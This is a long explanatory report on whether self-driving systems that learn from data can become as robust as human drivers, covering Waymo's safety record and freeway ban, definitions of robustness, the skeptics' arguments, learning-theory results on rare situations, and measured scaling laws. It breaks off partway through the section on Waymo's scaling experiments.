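# Can self-driving systems that learn from data become as robust as human drivers and animals?

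## The claim, and what robustness means in driving

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car. Most of that software now consists of statistical models that engineers fit to recorded and simulated driving. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, leads the American market. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and Waymo says their rate of injury-causing crashes is 82 percent below that of human drivers on comparable city streets. But on November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles saw a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier fixes had not stopped, and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

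The two facts concern partly different roads, since the human benchmark leaves out freeways, but they could both hold on the same road. A long-standing claim about machine learning is that driving systems that learn from data may perform acceptably on average but will lack the flexibility with which people and animals handle rare and new situations. If that is right, we would expect both facts to hold. Judging the claim requires specifying what "robust" means, because the word has several senses and a car can be robust in one but perform very badly in another.

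### How a current system is built

Around 2020, Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, described the classic design of a self-driving system in Ross's interview *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*. First, perception software turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and the objects on it. Prediction then estimates where other road users will go, which Pratt thought was by far the most problematic stage. Finally, planning picks a path. Engineers wrote rules by hand for some stages and trained neural networks for others. They could test each stage separately, but they had to decide in advance what it would pass to the next. For example, if the record for a pedestrian held only position and speed, the planner received no information about which way the pedestrian's head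 was turned.

End-to-end models remove that bottleneck. In the pure form, a single network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how the startup Wayve trained one transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, for the whole driving task, and how Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out, however, that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, in which error signals flow back through the entire network, and that such a network can still have distinct parts.

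Two kinds of training produce most of the driving behavior. In imitation learning, the network receives a recorded scene and outputs a path. The training program compares that path with what the human driver did and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator that rewards safe, smooth progress and penalizes bad outcomes, and training shifts the network towards whatever earned more reward. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the other traffic reacts to what the car does. A replayed recording is open-loop, because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions" (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

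A working self-driving car combines several components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that learns from images and text and can reason about a scene in words. Waymo trained the slower model using Google's Gemini so that it could apply general knowledge to unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, for example, the fast network finds the free space, but the vision-language model can indicate that turning around would be wiser. A third network uses both outputs to produce a path, and a separate validation layer, which also uses AI, checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The cars also carry detailed maps, which Waymo treats as one more input, useful in poor visibility and on complicated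 roads.

No driverless service runs on learned models alone, so this report calls a system "data-driven" if its behavior comes mainly from models fitted to data, even if it also contains maps and hand-written rules. Waymo uses maps and checks alongside its learned models. Wayve advertises a single network, but Understanding AI noticed that the company's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". People also set the boundaries within which any of these cars may drive. This makes it harder to judge the learned models by a car's successes and failures, since a car may handle an odd scene well because of a map or a rule, or fail because a map is out of date.

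### Averages, tails and repeated failures

Suppose one could sort all driving into kinds of situation, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write p for how often a kind occurs per mile, and f for the probability that the system fails when it meets that kind. The average failure rate per mile is then

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

F measures average performance, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. Robustness means continuing to drive safely and sensibly when the situation is rare, altered or new, so it depends on the values of f in situations that have little weight in F. A system can have a very low F and still fail almost every time in some kinds of situation, if those kinds are rare enough.

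The long tail of driving is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a notable share of the risk. If 10,000 kinds of odd scene each turn up once in ten million miles, a driver meets one of them every thousand miles on average, and nearly always a different one. These scenes can be ordinary. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* mentions a speed-limit sign standing between a freeway and its exit lane. A person sees from the context that the limit applies only to the exit.

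A rare situation appears only a few times in the training data, while a novel one is of a kind that doesn't appear there at all. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. The p's may change, as when a fleet moves from a dry city to a snowy one, or familiar things may look different. Engineers can change which situations are novel by generating artificial examples. Waymo (2026) presents a generative model that starts from a real event and continues it with invented camera and lidar images, in one case to test how Waymo's software evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. Once engineers add such scenes to the training data, the scenes are no longer novel to the network, even if no car in the fleet has met one on a road.

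The average failure rate is not enough to judge robustness, because two systems with the same rate can fail in different ways. Suppose systems A and B each fail once per 100,000 miles on average. A fails at random, with the same chance on every mile whatever the scene. B fails only at freeway ramps that crews have closed in one particular way. It meets such a ramp once per 100,000 miles on average and fails every time. Over ten million miles, each system fails about 100 times. In a trial of 100,000 miles, each has a 37 percent chance of not failing at all, so you can't tell them apart over modest mileage.

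Suppose a road crew closes one busy ramp in just that way for a night, and 200 cars from each fleet drive past it. Counting one mile per car, fleet A can expect 0.002 failures. All 200 of fleet B's cars fail, because they run the same software. If the construction season triples the number of closures, B's failure rate triples and A's stays the same. B's failures are reproducible, meaning they recur whenever that kind of situation does. But engineers who find the cause can remove them all with a single repair, whereas A's failures share no cause.

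One way to deal with a bad f is to avoid the situation. A system's operating domain is the set of places, roads, weather and speeds in which a company designs it to drive, or a regulator permits it to. These domains grow and shrink. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles expanded the company's domain on November 21, 2025, to include San Diego, Sacramento and other areas. Within a year, the same department had removed freeways from the domain.

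The operating domain also distinguishes the upper levels of automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its operating domain. A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a person could. Driverless taxis are Level 4, but much of the older skepticism was about Level 5.

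### The argument and who has made it

Put as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs like this:

1. Rare and novel situations carry much of the risk in driving.
2. Learning from data improves too slowly, or not at all, where data are thin.
3. Humans and animals cope in such situations without having had that kind of data.
4. So data-driven systems may reach acceptable averages, but they will not reach the robustness of humans and animals.

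Premise 1 is in some tension with the conclusion. If rare situations caused most of the harm, a system that handled them badly would also have a bad average, since its failures would show up in F. There are three ways such a system could still have a good average. It may gain so much in ordinary traffic, where people crash because they are drunk or looking at a phone, that it stays ahead even after losing some of that gain in rare situations. Its failures in rare situations may mostly end with a car stopped in an awkward place and nobody hurt. Or its operating domain may exclude the worst of those situations. How worrying the conclusion is depends on which of these explanations holds, which is an empirical question.

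The weaker reading of Premise 2 is that more data always helps but with diminishing returns, so the last improvements needed would take impractically long. The driver-assistance company Mobileye has offered a related theoretical argument. The stronger reading is that pattern-fitting is the wrong kind of process for the job, and no amount of driving data would be enough.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, leans towards the stronger. His 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* reprints much of a 2016 interview in which he said that machine learning depends on how closely the situations a system meets resemble those it trained on. He gave the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people and it would be best to wait. A car may get that right, or the mass of bodies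 may not match anything it has learned about individual pedestrians. By 2023 Marcus granted that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but said that edge cases, the unusual circumstances that confound learning algorithms, had not gone away. His new example was a driverless car that had just got stuck in concrete.

In *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (The Next Web, 2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed the trouble to a lack of common sense. Human drivers swerve around broken glass but drive over a paper bag. They drive straight at pigeons because they expect them to fly off, and they know that a child may follow a ball into the road. Mitchell traced this to knowledge about objects, causes and other minds that people are born with or pick up as infants. She thought that neither more training data nor more explicit rules would probably make up for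 its absence. Her argument adds an explanation to premise 3. If human drivers cope with a strange scene because they have lived in the world for years, then they did have plenty of data, though it wasn't driving data.

Pratt's version was milder. He told Ross that deep learning is "high-performance pattern matching" and that intelligence involves more than that. He compared a mother holding a child's hand at a corner with two teenagers on skateboards. A driver sees at once that the teenagers are more likely to jaywalk, because the driver knows what being a teenager is like and doesn't need 100,000 labeled cases to learn it. Engineers could train a network to make this distinction, but they would have to know it was needed. Pratt added, however, that nothing shows the problem is unsolvable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks summarized the worry in a 2019 reply to a Tesla enthusiast, writing that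 "average case performance does not include edge case performance".

François Chollet, then at Google, offers the most careful vocabulary in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it. Chollet calls this adaptation to "known unknowns". Broad generalization means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen, and one of Chollet's examples is a Level 5 car. The highest level, extreme generalization, means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet found it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species. Chollet calls the local kind "robustness" and the broad kind "flexibility", but people who want a robust car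 usually want a good deal of flexibility too.

Chollet also argues that enough training data can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. A low crash rate after hundreds of millions of miles therefore does not by itself demonstrate that a driverless fleet generalizes broadly. Chollet adds that generalization depends on whether the developers' experience is counted too. If a car handles a scene that its network never trained on because an engineer foresaw it and wrote a rule, that is generalization only if the developers are not counted as part of the system. Advocates of driverless cars could cite Chollet's concession that measuring skill is entirely appropriate when the specified task is all one wants, since a passenger who only wants to arrive unhurt may not care how the car would do on an unmapped road.

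Other companies expect scale to make self-driving systems robust. Understanding AI reports that leaders at Tesla and Wayve appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple architectures with more data and computing power have tended to beat hand-crafted ones. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups the startup Waabi with them. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI at Tesla, calls that company's approach the more scalable one, though strangecosmos, in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, also quotes him as saying that the end "is not near yet" for self-driving at scale. Waymo takes a position in between. Its software chief Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. But Waymo relies on a cycle of driving, flagging poor behavior, retraining and simulation to work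 through the long tail, and it bets that a vision-language model can help in situations far outside the standard training data. If the model does help, that weakens premise 2, because the knowledge needed for a rare road scene could come from text and images unrelated to driving.

The skeptical statements are between three and ten years old, and some have aged badly. In 2019 Brooks wrote that every trial of autonomous vehicles on public roads still had a safety person aboard, and that Waymo's Phoenix service was open to just 400 approved riders. By November 2026, according to Potter, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Pratt said that end-to-end learning had not worked very well, but the industry has since moved towards it. Mitchell expected the lack of common sense to be the main obstacle to wide deployment, yet deployment has expanded considerably. Brooks's predictions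 that early services would stay within limited areas and that Level 5 was decades off have held up better. These developments don't refute the skeptics' underlying argument, which always allowed for good average performance.

### Four ways to measure it

Crash rate is the sense of "robust" that matters most to anyone who might get hurt. Researchers count crashes of a given severity per million miles and compare the rate with a human benchmark for similar roads. This measures average performance, and it includes failures in rare situations, the "long tail", only when they cause a collision. For example, if a car drives into an empty construction zone and leaves without hitting anything, no crash is counted.

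That requires a second measure, the absence of reproducible failures. The evidence is whether the system fails again in the same kind of scene, especially after the company has tried to fix the problem. Recalls are useful because they date the repair. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 over ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo had to file another recall over closed lanes that November. A fleet could have a low crash rate and still do badly on this measure, as System B would if its ramps happened to be empty.

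A third sense of robustness is coping without outside help. A car may avoid both crashes and repeated errors because it keeps getting remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to a driverless car's queries or suggest what it should do. Fraunhofer describes an operator who looks at the camera image of an unknown object and tells the vehicle how to respond. In 2023 Marcus argued that no car was truly self-driving because each had a person either on board or watching remotely. Robustness in this sense could be measured as requests for assistance per thousand miles, or as the share of unusual situations that a car resolves alone. Ordinary drivers have no such staff, so comparing cars with them while ignoring this help overstates how robust the cars are.

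The last sense is transfer to new places, meaning how well a system drives in a city, country or climate from which it has no data. Marcus doubted in 2016 that software tuned to relaxed Palo Alto drivers would work in New York, and Wayve now argues that its network adapts to new cities more easily than older designs. A clean test would measure a system's first miles in a new place, before anyone has mapped the streets or retrained the model, but commercial launches seldom provide one. Waymo uses its detailed maps to speed up validation before the first public trip, so a smooth launch in a new city reflects both the company's preparation and any skill the network transferred from other places.

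## What learning theory says about rare situations

Training a driving network means adjusting its parameters to lower its error, or loss. The quantity engineers ultimately want to lower is the expected loss, which weights situations by frequency just as the average failure rate F does. Let p now be the share of scenes that belong to one kind of situation, and ℓ the network's average loss on that kind. Then

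L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

The expected loss is therefore an equally poor guide to robustness. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Getting that scene wrong every time adds only about p to the system's expected loss.

Suppose a rare situation has a probability p of one in a hundred million, and a complete failure in it counts as a loss of 1. Fixing that failure lowers the average loss L by 0.00000001. If the loss in ordinary driving is 0.01, a one percent improvement there lowers L by 0.0001, which is ten thousand times as much. Engineers can correct the imbalance by multiplying the loss for dangerous scenes, but they first have to know which scenes are dangerous.

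The weighting also favors shortcuts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention networks that decide whether to stop or go by copying the surrounding drivers instead of responding to whatever made those drivers stop. This works nearly all the time, so it adds almost nothing to the expected loss, but it fails when there are no other cars to copy.

Rare scenes still contribute a little to the loss. A network with enough capacity can get the motorcyclist right without getting anything else wrong, and the parameters that minimize expected loss then handle both. So the objective alone doesn't make data-driven systems fail in rare scenes. The difficulty is finding those parameters, which two theoretical arguments suggest takes a lot of data.

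### The curse of rarity

At each training step, the program uses the gradient to find the change in parameters that would reduce the loss on a batch of examples fastest, then moves the parameters a little in that direction. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient for driving as a whole, and the estimate varies from batch to batch. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that this variance becomes enormous when the events that matter are rare.

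*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), the journal version, contains the theorem. It divides the data into normal events A and critical events B. It assumes that the contributions of A to the gradient average out to zero, so only B provides useful information, and that the squared size of a contribution doesn't depend on whether the example came from A or B. Under these assumptions, the gradient estimate that uses all the data has at least 1/P(B) times the variance of an estimate that ignores the contributions from A. If one example in a million is a critical event, the variance is at least a million times larger, and a batch would have to be at least a million times bigger to bring it down to the same level.

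The variance is ten times larger for an event that is ten times less likely. Liu and Feng write that it grows exponentially with rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm, so an event with a probability of one in a million has rarity six.

The two assumptions are also hard to justify at the same point in training. Liu and Feng defend the second mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But a network then has a great deal to learn from ordinary driving, so the first assumption fails. It becomes plausible once the network has mastered ordinary driving. They illustrate the first assumption with a different task, in which a model learns to make the cars around a test vehicle behave dangerously, and uneventful data really do contain nothing useful for that. They add that neither assumption has to hold exactly, which is fair, but the million-fold figure is best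 read as an indication of the problem rather than a measurement of it.

The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train on B, but B is hard to find. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, while those in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. As a system improves, it also produces fewer failures to learn from.

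If engineers know the kinds of situation a system will meet and can choose how often each one appears in training, theory gives them some guidance. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) works through an example with four kinds of situation, which make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of what the system will meet, on the assumption that one example is enough to master a kind. With only two training examples, the best policy ignores the two rarer kinds. With twenty, the best shares are close to equal, at 29, 27, 24 and 20 percent, and the expected share of unmastered situations is 0.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if the training data match the frequencies on the road. So a developer who can collect only a few examples does better to leave out rare situations, but one who can collect many does better to include them more often than they occur on the road.

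In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng wrote that the safety of self-driving cars was "significantly below that of human drivers" and that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available. They repeated the point about Level 4 in the 2024 version. Both versions predate today's fleets, and Waymo's reported injury-crash rate is hard to reconcile with their verdict on safety. Their mathematics still holds, since it concerns rare events and not averages, but the difficulty it describes evidently did not prevent a good average safety record.

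### Signal against noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and derive a rate of improvement. Their derivation, in the companion post *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), is simple enough to check. Both men lead Mobileye, which promotes its own alternative to plain scaling, called scenario boosting, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that more data is not enough.

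The paper describes an artificial world with two kinds of data. Nine in ten examples are of one common type, which has two equally correct answers, as when a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. The recording contains only one of the two answers, picked at random. The remaining tenth consists of many rare cases, each with a single correct answer. The learner is a small network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the stepwise procedure described above, with one example per step.

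A rare case with probability p turns up about pT times in T training steps. Each time, it pushes a particular combination of parameters in the same direction, towards the right answer, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.

Meanwhile, the network keeps training on common examples. It may already have learned that both answers are equally good, but each recording contains only one of them, so each example still pushes the parameters toward that answer. These pushes average out to zero, but their sum drifts like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Each push is spread over d dimensions, where d is the number of values in the network's input, so only about 1/√d of it affects the combination that matters for the rare case. After T steps, the accumulated noise in that combination is therefore about √(T/d).

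Dividing signal by noise gives p√(Td). For the network to learn the case reliably this ratio has to be at least about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d p²), up to a constant factor.

Because the probability is squared, a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times the data. With d = 1,000, the network needs ten million steps to learn a case with a probability of one in 100,000, and sees it about 100 times in those steps. For a case with a probability of one in a million, it needs a billion steps and sees the case about 1,000 times. A rarer case therefore takes longer to appear and must also appear more times before the network learns it.

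However, the penalty matters only for cases where p is less than 1/d, a threshold the post doesn't discuss. If p is larger, the formula gives fewer steps than it takes to see the case even once, so the noise adds no delay beyond the wait for the first example.

To get from one case to the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts: the k-th most common case has a frequency proportional to k to the power −β, with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. Suppose the network has mastered every case down to rank k and none beyond. Its error ε is then the total probability of the cases beyond k, which is proportional to k to the power −(β−1). Expressing the frequency of the k-th case in terms of ε and putting it into the formula for T gives

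ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

With β = 2, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data; with β = 1.25, the exponent is −0.1 and it takes 1,024 times as much. As β approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the data needed to halve the error grows without limit.

### How much of this is rarity

Other theorists have worked out the same problem without noise, which makes it possible to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of noise. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) considers a learner that meets Zipf-distributed cases and memorizes each one at first sight. In the notation used here, its error falls as T to the power −(β−1)/β, an exponent twice as large as Mobileye's. Novikov derives the same formula and reports that studies of debugging, assembly and repair work had also produced it.

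| Tail | Exponent if one example is enough | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent with Mobileye's noise | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| β = 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

Rarity alone slows learning. In Mobileye's model, noise from training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also squares the amount of data required. The rare cases have fixed answers, so a learner that stored each one would know it after a single example. The derivation therefore shows that SGD is slow to use the information in the data. It doesn't support Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's conclusion that heavy tails and ambiguity create "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which would mean that the data doesn't contain enough information.

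It is unclear whether modern training is equally slow. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) confirms that plain gradient descent does poorly on Zipf-distributed data, but also cites evidence that Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, overcomes this difficulty. The paper studies imbalanced frequencies, not random labels, so it doesn't refute the noise argument. But the large language models whose scaling Mobileye cites as real-world confirmation were trained with Adam or a close variant, not the plain SGD assumed in the derivation.

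Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also conjecture that deep networks would do worse than their one-layer example, because noise would compound from layer to layer. The best-known measurements suggest otherwise, at least for network size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger networks needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, and that the ratio of depth to width made little difference.

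The match between the derived exponent of 0.1 and the "empirical ballpark" is weak evidence too, because it depends on setting β to 1.25, and neither post estimates β from driving data. Novikov concludes that one cannot infer the mechanism from the curve, because three quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape: a heavy tail of situations, a mixture of fast and slow learners, and a particular spread in how quickly different components of the error shrink.

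### Nothing learned from one case helps with another

The most important assumption for driving in the Mobileye derivation, made in its appendix, is that the rare cases have little in common. Their correct answers may be chosen "independently at random", and their inputs are nearly as unrelated because each case has its own direction in the input space. A network could therefore learn 9,999 of these cases and still have no better than a 50% chance of getting the next one right.

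On a road, this would mean that learning to stop for a fallen motorcyclist does not help a system respond to a fallen cyclist. A driver who had learned both would still have to guess about a pedestrian who had tripped. Actual road scenes are related, though. Not driving over the person is right in all three cases, and a network that represents "person on the ground" can use one case to learn the others. Such transfer is the main reason to hope that a data-driven system could cope with rare situations, but the derivation assumes there is none. The memorization models behind the table also leave it out, and Novikov acknowledges that the model represents neither the transfer of skills nor generalization.

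*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a sharper version of the same assumption. It considers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For such facts, the paper proves a lower bound on errors that holds for any learning algorithm, not only SGD. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a language model that has had only its initial training to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. By contrast, language models seldom misspell words, because spelling has patterns to learn.

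Most rare driving scenes seem closer to spelling, which follows patterns, than to birthdays, which have to be learned one by one. For example, a system that treats large solid objects as obstacles doesn't need to have seen an airplane on the road, rare as that is. Other rare scenes are more like birthdays. The meaning of an unfamiliar hand signal or local traffic sign is partly a convention, and a system can't always work it out from the conventions it already knows.

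Shared structure also doesn't eliminate the problem of rare cases. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial languages in which a few layers of rules generate every example, and some rules are far rarer than others. Deep networks can exploit the layers, but they can't deduce the rare rules from the common ones. In classifying whole examples, the error falls at the same slow rate as in the memorization models. In predicting the next word, the rare rules change the level at which the loss settles but not the exponent of the learning curve. Similarly, a driving network might handle a new scene made of familiar parts but still need separate data for any part that is rare.

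A system can also avoid errors in situations it has not learned, without transferring knowledge from other situations. Kalai and colleagues point out that errors are not inevitable for a model that may answer "I don't know". Similarly, a car could notice that a scene is unfamiliar and slow down, stop or ask for help, although stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

### The disputed exponents

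Apart from the derivation, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the empirical claim that error falls as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent below 0.1. They attribute this to the "Chinchilla law", named after a DeepMind language model. From this they calculate that reducing an error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take about 10²⁰ times as much data. In the companion post, the target is 10⁻⁶ and the corresponding figure is 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

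The Chinchilla study doesn't report that exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The exponents are close to 0.3 for both data and model size. Kaplan and colleagues found lower exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for model size and 0.050 for computing power.

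Much of the gap probably comes from the constant 1.69, which is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because even a perfect model can't always predict which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves without such a constant, and a curve that levels off above zero looks flatter if one assumes it approaches zero. For example, if a model is so large that its size no longer limits it, the Chinchilla formula implies that increasing its training text from 100 billion to a trillion tokens reduces the data term almost by half, from 0.34 to 0.18, but reduces the total loss by only 8 percent, from 2.03 to 1.87.

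The calculation in the post is about the number of examples. Mobileye's figure would be easier to defend if it referred to computing power, because *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fits a curve with a floor and gets an exponent of about 0.1 for computing power, twice Kaplan's value.

The choice of exponent matters a great deal because reducing error a hundredfold requires 100^(1/α) times the data. With α = 0.1, that is 10²⁰, the post's figure. With α = 0.3, it is 10^6.7, or about 4.6 million, which is some twenty trillion times less. With Hoffmann's fitted 0.28, it is about 14 million. Few companies could collect even several million times more data by driving alone. For the target of 10⁻⁶, an exponent of 0.3 gives a factor of about 2 × 10¹³ instead of 10⁴⁰.

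These numbers all describe cross-entropy loss on text, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast for driving. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Unlike an error rate, it can't fall to 10⁻⁴, because its floor is 1.69. The corresponding loss for a driving model is high whenever the recorded human driver did something the model had given a low probability, even something harmless such as changing lanes a little early. But a crash depends on whether the path the car finally takes is safe. A model can therefore get much better at predicting lane changes without becoming safer, and a correction that barely changes its average loss can make it much safer. Waymo has measured scaling laws directly on driving data, and those are better evidence than any analogy with text.

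Kaplan's team found that its models' improvements carried over to unfamiliar kinds of text, a form of transfer under distribution shift that bears on robustness. The loss was higher on text that differed from the training text, by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on familiar text as the models improved. These losses are again averages, so they give little information about the oddest passages in the test.

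### Situations of a kind not yet seen

All of this concerns situations that are rare but present in the data. There is also a simple way to estimate how often to expect novel situations. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their wartime codebreaking. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives the estimate as the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

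Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual scenes, which analysts have sorted into 1,500 kinds, and 600 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual scene will be of a new kind is 600/10,000, or 6 percent. Dividing by the number of kinds instead would wrongly give 40 percent. The estimate assumes that any of the 10,000 scenes was equally likely to have come last. The last scene was new when it arrived if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 600 scenes. The next scene should be about as likely to be new as the last one was.

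More driving lowers the probability of meeting an unseen kind, but slowly if the tail is heavy. The memorization models describe the same probability, so their exponents apply. To cut it from 6 percent to 0.6 percent, the fleet would need 100 times as many scenes if β = 2, and 100,000 times as many if β = 1.25. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raised the practical concern that, with a heavy tail, it might never be economical to discover enough of the unknown hazards before launch.

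According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the estimate converges in relative terms for distributions whose tails resemble a power law, which is the case considered here, though it can fail to do so for some others. A related formula predicts how many new kinds of situations a further stretch of driving would reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) reports that this formula performs well until the new sample is as large as the old one and can become unstable after that.

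The estimate assumes that the next scene comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it fails under distribution shift, for example in a city that has just legalized a new type of scooter. It also depends on how finely the analysts divide scenes into classes, so whether a scene counts as novel is partly their decision. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) classified 113,767 segments of simulated drives. With one limited set of features, the segments fell into 175 observed classes. The full classification left 3,702 possible classes with no examples, too many to analyze in detail.

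Developers making a safety case can estimate how common a kind of situation must be for their data to be likely to include it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does this for highway driving. To have a 95 percent chance of including one particular kind that makes up one scene in a million, a dataset needs about three million scenes. Kinds much rarer than that may well be missing from a dataset of that size.

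Good–Turing estimates how often an unseen kind of situation will turn up, not how often the car will fail, since a system may handle an unseen kind well. The rate of unseen kinds roughly determines the error rate only when cases share no pattern, as with people's birthdays.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem does not settle it

People sometimes cite a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that no learner could handle novel situations. The theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that every learning algorithm does only as well as guessing on inputs outside its training data, when performance is averaged over all possible ways the world could be.

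For example, suppose a system faces three scenes it has never met, and each calls for either braking or driving on. There are eight possible combinations of correct answers. Whatever the system does, it gets all three scenes right under one combination, two scenes right under three combinations, one scene right under another three, and none right under the last. Averaged over all eight combinations, it gets 1.5 scenes out of three right, the same as tossing a coin, and no amount of training on other scenes changes that average.

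The proof is sound, but it gives all eight worlds equal weight. In most of them, scenes that look almost identical call for opposite responses. In one, a car should brake for a child lying in the road and drive on for an adult. Real roads are nothing like a random draw from these worlds, because objects obey the same physics in rare scenes as in common ones, and people design roads and signs so that strangers can understand them. A learner whose built-in assumptions fit those regularities can do much better than chance on scenes it has never met, though it would do worse in hypothetical worlds that lack them.

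Mobileye's derivation allows the correct answers for rare cases to be random, which applies the no-free-lunch assumption to the tail only. If those answers are random, past cases don't help any learner, network or animal, with new ones. (The p² requirement applies only to SGD.) Liu and Feng put a human driver's training at typically under 100 hours, which is under 3,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. In the earlier example, where each of 10,000 kinds of odd scene occurs once in ten million miles, a driver would meet about three kinds in 3,000 miles and about 500 in half a million miles, a long driving life. If people cope with most of the rest, as premise 3 states, they must be using structure that those scenes share with one another or with life off the road. These theorems don't imply that only brains can use that structure, nor do they guarantee that a network trained on driving logs will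 find it.

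## Measured scaling and tests on rare or unfamiliar scenes

One way to measure whether a network trained on driving logs finds that structure is to add data and computing power and see how fast the errors fall. Another is to test trained models on scenes chosen or altered to be difficult.

### What more data and computing power bought

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, took the first approach at Waymo. They trained 84 transformers, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Each model receives five seconds of history, which includes the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. It predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, usually including the Waymo car. The loss is cross-entropy, as in a language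 model, but the models predict small steps of movement instead of words.

The Waymo team assumed that the loss has the same form as in the Chinchilla study, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the model size and D is the number of training examples instead of tokens. With a fixed computing budget C, a developer can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many. The team tried a range of model sizes at each of seven budgets and recorded which gave the lowest loss. The best N grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best D in proportion to C^0.44, so with ten times the computing budget, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

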